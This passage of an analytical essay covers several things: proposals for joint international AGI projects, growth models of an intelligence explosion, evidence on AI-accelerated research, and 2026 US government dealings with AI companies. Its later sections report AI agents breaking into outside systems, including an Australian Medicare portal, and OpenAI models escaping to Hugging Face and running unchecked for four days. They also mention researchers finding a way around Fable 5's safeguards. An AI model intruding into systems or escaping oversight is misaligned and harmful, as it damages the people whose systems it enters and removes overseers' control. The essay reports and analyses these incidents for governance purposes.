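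The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their role in the chip supply chain. They would hire one or more companies to do the work. Members would ban other large training runs unless the project approved them and could check that the resulting models wouldn't be able to automate much AI research. Forethought's draft treaty defines large training runs as those above 10²⁷ calculations.

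Votes would be proportional to each country's investment. With 52 per cent, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These include limits on how the AI may behave, when to deploy a model and whether to publish its weights. The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent of the votes, so all nine together would have 67 per cent, just over two thirds. The United States could block any major decision but could not make one by itself.

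Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The project would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought admits that the US might refuse the switches, and suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

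These safeguards determine how many centres of power the project would leave. If they worked, the United States could not easily leave and take the AI with it, and the project would be a single centre of power under joint control. If they failed, the United States would have half the computing power and probably enough expertise to continue alone, and its partners would have helped fund what became an American national project.

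Countries outside the project would also benefit if they neither attacked members nor trained large models without permission. The plan reserves 10 per cent of the equity for these countries, half divided equally and half by population. They could buy some AI services and the products of AI research, and the project would promise to respect their sovereignty and give them a fair share of newly valuable resources. Countries that broke the rules would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade with members. China could join later as an investor, but not as a founder.

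The arrangements would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This would prevent the founders from settling the world's future before they understood it. But by then the project might be a de facto world government, and whoever controlled it could refuse to give up power. The promise to renegotiate would depend on the same kill switches and divided weights.

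Forethought argues that the United States might accept a shared project because it would give up relatively little. It would share the costs, recruit foreign researchers more easily, secure its chip supply and largely control the resulting monopoly. Its allies' threats might not need to be very credible, since they would be asking for so little. But the author thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity than to expect an intelligence explosion, which makes such a project less likely. He has also become less sure that one would be desirable.

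### An agreement to stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), from MIRI, proposes halting the race through a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the size of training runs, ban research towards superintelligence, track AI chips and check how their owners used them. People could still use today's safe AI systems.

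| | Intelsat for AGI | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Build AGI in one joint project | Prevent superintelligence until it can be developed safely |
| Main parties | The United States and eight allies | The United States and China |
| American lead | The joint project inherits it | The United States gives it up |
| China's gain | A minority stake, or benefits as an outsider | An end to the American race for superintelligence |
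| Main enforcement | Trade benefits, kill switches and divided weights | Chip tracking, training limits and research bans |

A leader would find the joint project much easier to accept than a halt, because it could keep advancing with its allies' help. China would have more reason to prefer the halt, since under the joint project it would depend on promises from a group that America dominated. A halt would also leave several states able to check one another, if none of them already had a decisive advantage.

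Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it. As algorithms improve, a training run small enough to be legal could produce a dangerous model. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

### What governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said that he and Xi Jinping would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The pledge placed no limit on what either country could build. Trump also promised to host Xi in Washington in the autumn.

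Before that second summit, the United States proposed a system through which it and China would alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Excluding them removed one of the few things Washington could have traded for Chinese restraint.

At the September summit, both governments accepted the incident channel, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said the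 two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI.

The dialogue was due to continue when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

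An incident channel could still prevent a war. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by mistake, the US government could explain before China's government treated it as an attack. The channel could also carry the kind of warnings MAIM depends on. But the channel gives neither country a share in the other's AI, a right to inspect it or a way to stop an intelligence explosion.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. So far, the plan commits Britain to seeking an agreement but does not bind other countries. The compact would address how countries should manage AI, but would leave open how they should divide control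 of it.

### Before or after the leader is known

A simple bargaining model with invented numbers shows how a clear leader affects the terms. Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it wins. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from a fight. Any division that gives each state more than 40 is better for both than fighting.

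Suppose instead that one of them has a 95 per cent chance of winning. It expects 85 from fighting, so it will give up at most 15. Its rival expects to lose 5 from fighting, so it would do better to accept almost nothing. The rival's remaining chance of winning accounts for 5 of the leader's maximum offer, and the damage a fight would do to the leader accounts for the other 10. A state that is far behind can therefore bargain mainly with its ability to cause harm. If better defences removed that ability, it could expect at most 5.

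Two states should get more equal terms by bargaining early, when neither knows who will win. But this uncertainty helps only if both are realistic about their chances. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. Early on, governments may also doubt that the prize exists. Forethought expects a joint project to be more likely once American leaders take an intelligence explosion seriously, which might not happen until one has begun.

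A leader might offer a rival a 15 per cent share today, but it could take that share back once it was dominant. The rival would foresee this and might prefer to attack while it still could. To prevent that, the leader would have to act before it became dominant and give the rival something hard to take back, such as part of the encrypted weights or a working kill switch.

One paper in Forethought's series proposes agreeing on a procedure early and settling the terms later. When AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Governments could accept this procedure before they knew who would lead, and would start bargaining over the terms when the danger was hard to ignore.

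If American AI were advancing at ten times today's pace, a one-month pause would give up as much progress as developers now make in ten months. But it would shorten the American lead over a rival that didn't pause by only a month, so the US would keep most of a 6-to-12-month lead. A month is very little time to draft treaties, and Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work in practice.

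## How far a lead in time grows into a lead in capability

A project three months ahead of its rivals may have AI that is slightly better than theirs or many times better, depending mainly on whether research speeds up or slows down once AI does it. Much of the dispute over whether a leader could pull far ahead is about the value of one number in a simple economic growth model, the returns to software research (r).

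### The growth model

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and let C be the amount of compute. If AI does all the research, the number of AI researchers is proportional to S × C, because a project can run more of them by adding chips or by reducing the compute each one needs. Doubling S therefore doubles the number of researchers without any new chips.

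Two frictions work against this. Researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies the pace of progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Improvements also get harder to find. Developers have already made some of the easiest, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Each doubling of S therefore divides the pace that a given workforce can achieve by 2^β. Putting these together gives:

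growth rate of S ∝ (S × C)^λ × S^(−β) = C^λ × S^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Since r equals λ/β, the growth rate rises when r is above 1, because the extra researchers outweigh the harder problems. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Tadepalli (2026) proves in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, in a closely related model, software becomes infinite in finite time when returns are above 1. Real software would reach some limit first, so these equations can describe only the earlier part of an explosion.

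### What happens to a three-month lead

If software quality doubles at a constant rate, a three-month lead makes the leader's software 2^(3/d) times as good as the follower's, where d is the doubling time in months. That is 1.4 times as good if d is six months and 8 times as good if d is one month. The ratio stays the same as both projects improve.

Suppose instead that the leader's first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. This corresponds to an r of about 1.5 if λ is 1. The follower goes through the same explosion three months later.

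| Leader's doublings | Months since the leader's start | Follower's doublings | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 2 times |
| 5 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 4.4 times |
| 8 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 11 times |
| 10 | 13.4 | 5.3 | 26 times |

The lead is three months in every row. In the last row, the leader could do the follower's work with one twenty-sixth of the chips, or run 26 times as many equally good researchers on the same chips. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate recent software gains at about threefold a year from better training methods and another threefold from improvements made after training. At that combined pace of about ninefold a year, a 26-fold gap is worth about a year and a half of progress. Tadepalli uses a narrower measure, on which AI gets about 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that pace, the gap is worth three and a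 half years.

The tenth doubling takes only 12 days, far less than a training run takes today. Developers would have to improve models without retraining them from scratch, or use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If neither were possible, progress would stop accelerating well before the tenth doubling.

A limit on how good software can get would eventually close the gap. Suppose the limit is ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the starting level. The leader reaches it after 13.4 months and the follower after 16.4. The leader's advantage is 26-fold when it reaches the limit, 12-fold a month later, and 4.5-fold after two months, and it disappears after three. The leader would have to turn its advantage into something more lasting within those three months.

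In the example, both projects also have equal compute. If the follower had half as much and λ were 1, its research would run at half the speed, and it would complete its tenth doubling 16 months after the leader. Both the lead in time and the gap in capability would then grow. Copying the leader's methods or stealing its model would shrink both.

### How large r is

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In Tadepalli's data, AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading developers about 2.4-fold. That is 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of staff.

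Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes from similar comparisons that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made another estimate using computer vision. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used chess programs, and Ho and Parker Whitfill used both language models and computer vision. Tadepalli collects all these estimates. The last column below applies each central value to the example of a three-month lead, with a first doubling that takes three months and λ = 1.

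| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range | Leader's advantage after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 times |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 2.8 times |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 9 times |
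| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 89 times |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None given | 1–4 | 2 to 310 times |

Most of the ranges for r include values both above and below 1, so the evidence doesn't establish whether software progress would accelerate at all. Even among estimates above 1, the leader's advantage varies widely. With an r of 1.07, the same three-month lead produces a gap of less than threefold after ten doublings, which take the leader more than two years. With an r of 1.89, the gap is 89-fold and the doublings take ten months. People who expect an intelligence explosion can therefore disagree about whether it would leave anyone far ahead.

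The data are also poor. Published rates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli had to compare staff growth since late 2022 with efficiency gains measured from April 2024 to November 2025. Developers were acquiring far more chips in the years these estimates cover, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from the extra compute, which would make the estimates of r too high.

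In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated the size of an explosion from three unknowns: r, how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over completely, and how far software is from its limits. They guess there is about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. At three times today's pace, a three-month lead is worth nine months of today's progress.

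Most of this work treats AI researchers as interchangeable, so that enough mediocre ones can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides software progress into efficiency, which is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it can already handle, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can handle. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans slow everything else down, and if only capability improves, the project has to spread the same compute over more tasks, so its AI workforce doesn't grow.

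Tadepalli measures capability with data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that AI completes half the time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. His central estimate of the returns to capability is 3.45, well above his 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases, but he warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are mainly useful for showing what researchers should measure next. The speed at which AI becomes cheaper to run accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than any other input.

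His model counts AI with better research judgment than any human only as a gain in efficiency, so an explosion could be more likely than his figures suggest. It leaves out researchers' need for chips to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely.

### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

A project with a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips might leave most of them waiting to test their ideas. How much this limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and experiment compute start out equally important. If σ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers produce 1.8 times as much research, and no number of researchers can more than double it. If σ is 2, ten times as many produce 4.3 times as much, and adding more can keep increasing the total.

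In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that if σ is above 1, recursive self-improvement makes software progress explode whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this unlikely, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

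Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If the companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, compute and employees are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu used this reasoning to estimate σ at 2.58.

But the largest models also grew during those years, and some ideas may need testing on models of nearly that size. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, each experiment had become more expensive relative to salaries. Their estimate of σ then fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all. The same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, therefore support opposite conclusions depending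 on whether raw compute or near-frontier experiments are counted.

The second estimate rests on an especially weak assumption. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend heavily on experiments, which shows that the ratio differs between developers. The first estimate doesn't depend on the ratio's exact size, but it too could be wrong if the ratio changed over time.

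People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers need fewer experiments because they can choose more promising ideas, catch mistakes before a run starts, and test on small models whose results predict those of large ones. The model behind the second estimate allows for such predictions but assumes that researchers never get better at making them, though AI researchers might well improve.

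Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms also advance frontier models in the same proportion, so a project could still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. Their point answers the reply only if researchers have to test their ideas at close to full scale.

Evidence from inside a leading developer doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher, counting only those who ran experiments, reached a record in August 2026 as the use of AI agents increased. But the company's compute had also grown significantly. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

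If experiments are the bottleneck, a project with a few months' lead and an ordinary share of the world's chips couldn't pull far ahead through software alone. The capability gap would depend much more on who owned the most compute.

### What AI already does inside the companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains some of the most detailed published evidence on how much research AI has taken over. Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from a few per cent before early 2025 to more than 80 per cent. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code but not the quality.

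In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how their output with its best model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier METR research found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

In a more controlled test, each new Claude model tries to speed up the code for training a small AI system. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic cautions that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so it does not mean that real training runs have become 52 times faster. The test shows that Claude is now far better than people at optimising code towards a fixed goal.

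Claude has also carried out a longer project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But humans chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

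Choosing what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic selected 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude to propose the next step, showing it only the work done up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human's step or the model's was better. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and its best in April 2026 won 64 per cent. But using only moments when the human had chosen badly favoured the models. In 127 other cases, where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude's judgment is improving, but these results don't show that it is better than a good researcher's.

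OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human workday. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. The company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such measures suggest.

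If AI makes 80 per cent of research work eight times faster and leaves the other 20 per cent unchanged, the whole process becomes only 3.3 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI on the first 80 per cent would make the whole process only 5 times faster. At Anthropic, human code review is already becoming a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. To remove such limits, AI has to take over the remaining tasks, many of which require judgment.

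### How much progress has sped up

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

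Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The figure doesn't show that other developers are falling behind.

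METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), faster growth in training compute can't explain the acceleration. The website Globaia says the gains come mainly from AI helping human researchers. Working alone, AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

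Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers accelerate. In August it had told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same report. METR could therefore see that Anthropic was much closer to doubling its speed than the public wording suggested.

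Progress had also sped up before AI did much research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new training method can produce a large acceleration without any self-improvement. METR's comparison period falls almost entirely after April 2024, so Anthropic's recent speedup is an increase over an already faster pace.

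Doubling the pace is well short of compressing years of progress into months, and it doesn't show that r is above 1. When AI first takes over a large share of research, progress gets a one-time speedup whatever r is, and it becomes clear only later whether the speedup keeps growing or fades. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Even without further acceleration, a three-month lead at twice the earlier pace equals six months of progress at the earlier pace.

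### Software, chips and factories

The worked examples so far have kept compute fixed, as in an explosion driven only by software. AI could also speed up its own development by designing better chips, or by building and running the factories that make chips, robots and power plants. Explosions driven in these ways would be slower than a software explosion, and the leader would need much more help from others.

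| What AI improves | What the leader needs from others | Time for gains to arrive | Who gains power besides the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Little beyond electricity for chips it already has | Days to months | The government where its data centres are |
| Chip designs | Chip factories and their specialised machines | Months to years | Chipmakers, their suppliers and the states that license exports |
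| Chip production and wider industry | Land, energy, materials, factories and workers or robots | Years | Large industrial economies and owners of scarce resources |

In a software explosion, the leader could use a better algorithm without telling any supplier. To use a better chip design, it would have to show the design to a manufacturer, which could raise its price or make similar chips for the leader's rivals. The manufacturer's government could also stop the sale. An industrial explosion would involve even more companies and countries.

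Chips account for roughly half of AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year, while software improvements have contributed a combined 9 times, so compute accounts for about 40 per cent of the total, measured in doublings. Tadepalli uses an estimate that compute explains 54 per cent of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. A leader cut off from new chips would therefore have to make software progress about twice as fast to maintain today's overall pace.

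In the growth model, suppliers have the most leverage when r is below 1. Rapid software progress is then possible only while compute keeps growing, and steady growth in compute supports r/(1−r) doublings of software for each doubling of compute. With an r of 0.8, that is four doublings. If the leader's compute doubled every nine months, its software would eventually double every two and a quarter months, and a three-month lead would give it a 2.5-fold advantage in software. If new chips stopped arriving, each further doubling would take longer than the last. If r is above 1, software progress accelerates on the chips the leader already has, and an embargo comes too late to stop it.

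The disputes over r and experiments therefore also affect how many actors we should expect to have a say. If r is high and experiments need few chips, the leader would be more likely to dominate. If r is low, or researchers can't replace experiments, suppliers and rivals with large stocks of chips would have more power. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. That would do much less against a software explosion inside a single company, unless other countries held enough of the chips the company was using.

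The three kinds of explosion could also follow one another. A company might go through a software explosion alone, then use its much better AI to design chips and plan factories. It would still need suppliers, but it could offer them technology that nobody else had, and they might compete to work with it. The suppliers would have the most leverage if they agreed on terms before the software explosion began.

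Dependence on suppliers can concentrate power in one state rather than spread it among several. The US government can restrict sales of advanced chips, and it has persuaded allies to restrict sales of the machines that make them. A slower intelligence explosion that relied on new chips could therefore make every American AI company more dependent on the US government and give that government a way to hold back foreign rivals.

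## Whether governments would notice and act in time

A government can take control of a runaway project only while the project still needs the government's permission. Officials would have to notice that the project's abilities had jumped, have the legal power to intervene, be willing to use it, and be able to run the project or at least supervise it. The American government's dealings with AI companies in 2026 give some evidence on all four conditions, although no company was going through an intelligence explosion at the time.

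### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The year's first confrontation was over who sets the limits on military use of AI. Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified government systems but ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday evening to agree. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or to force it to adapt its model by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supplies.

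Anthropic rejected the administration's ultimatum. That Friday, Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation (Hendrix, 2026, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). The legal-affairs site Lawfare notes that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act. The administration went from an ultimatum to a government-wide ban in three days, but the ban only stopped the government from buying the model and gave it no control over the model.

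The military found Claude hard to give up. Before the deadline, one official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now". By 4 March, The Washington Post was reporting that American forces were using Claude in the war against Iran. Other agencies soon began making exceptions to the ban, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban on 26 March and ruled against the government again in August, finding that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable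 in military operations. Lin's ruling stayed in effect, so the law was still unsettled seven months after the ultimatum.

### Mythos and the voluntary review

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos and gave access only to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release could have endangered critical infrastructure. Anthropic made this decision itself and briefed the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026).

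Ten days later, Amodei was at the White House, where officials wanted wider access to the model for the government. By the end of April, they also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports. They cited security and a shortage of compute, though Anthropic denied that compute was a constraint. The White House did not issue an order.

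Trump was due to sign an executive order on such models on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

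He signed a revised version on 2 June. The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order puts the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models are covered, using classified tests. It rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing.

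The order would be a poor warning system for an intelligence explosion. Its classified tests measure hacking ability, so a model would not qualify just for being exceptionally good at AI research. The 30-day period comes before a planned release, so it would not apply if a company kept its best model for its own research. Developers can ask the government to assess a model still under development, but they don't have to.

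The order might also help keep a powerful model in very few hands. Just Security points out that the order sets no date for public release, so the government and a developer could agree to share a model with only a few trusted partners indefinitely. If both wanted exclusive control, they could get it this way without a seizure.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the administration imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5, without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign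 employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours.

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, an Anthropic investor and compute supplier, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports that, according to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the method exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

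The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic agreed in return to work with officials on protocols for these and future models and to tell them about malicious activity. It also added a safeguard against the method Amazon had found. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence back. Also in June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

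The shutdown was the strongest action the government took against an AI company all year, and Commerce took it without a hearing or a public standard. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised export controls as the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the administration.

### Proposals for public ownership

While officials argued about releases, some politicians proposed that the public own part of the AI companies. On 2 June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax, payable in shares, and place it in a public fund. The public would get voting rights, board seats and dividends (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies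 such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea a "partnership".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials for months. Sacks opposed the idea because he thought it would merge corporate and government power. Trump's remark was credible because his administration already holds stakes in about 20 private companies, according to an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

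Sanders's bill would give a public fund half the votes and several board seats, which could let it block a company's major decisions, while Trump's partnership might be only a financial investment. When Trump returned to the subject of AI safety in September, Congress had not passed Sanders's bill, and neither proposal had produced a public stake in a leading AI developer.

### The September accord and what followed

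On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By then, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models had got into outside systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies accepted. They would monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of it.

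The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", created no legal duties but mentions that laws might eventually follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The auditors and committees would report within each company, and the accord gives no official the power to stop a training run.

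In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It had begun the investigation in the summer, so an existing agency was using an ordinary legal power to compel information while the White House relied on promises.

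### Seeing the jump

In each of the year's main episodes, officials depended on a company for information. Anthropic told them about Mythos, and Amazon told them about the flaw in Fable 5. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, argued in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) that only Anthropic's choice not to release Mythos widely kept it from doing serious damage. A company hoping to win an intelligence explosion would have much less reason to volunteer what it knew.

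Governments can learn of AI incidents months late. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, even though the system was its own, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A jump in an AI's research ability could be harder to notice, because it would happen on a company's private computers and might leave no victim to report it.

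Companies may also lose track of what their models are doing, and even an honest developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and operated unchecked on the internet for four days.

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that outside experts can detect an acceleration if they have enough access. But METR had this access only because the company allowed it, and no American official had a standing right to the same.

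OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed his order, says that policymakers have limited visibility into progress towards recursive self-improvement. It proposes a federal law under which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, and outside assessors would periodically examine developers' most capable internal systems and their measurements of self-improvement. Developers would also share those measurements with CAISI.

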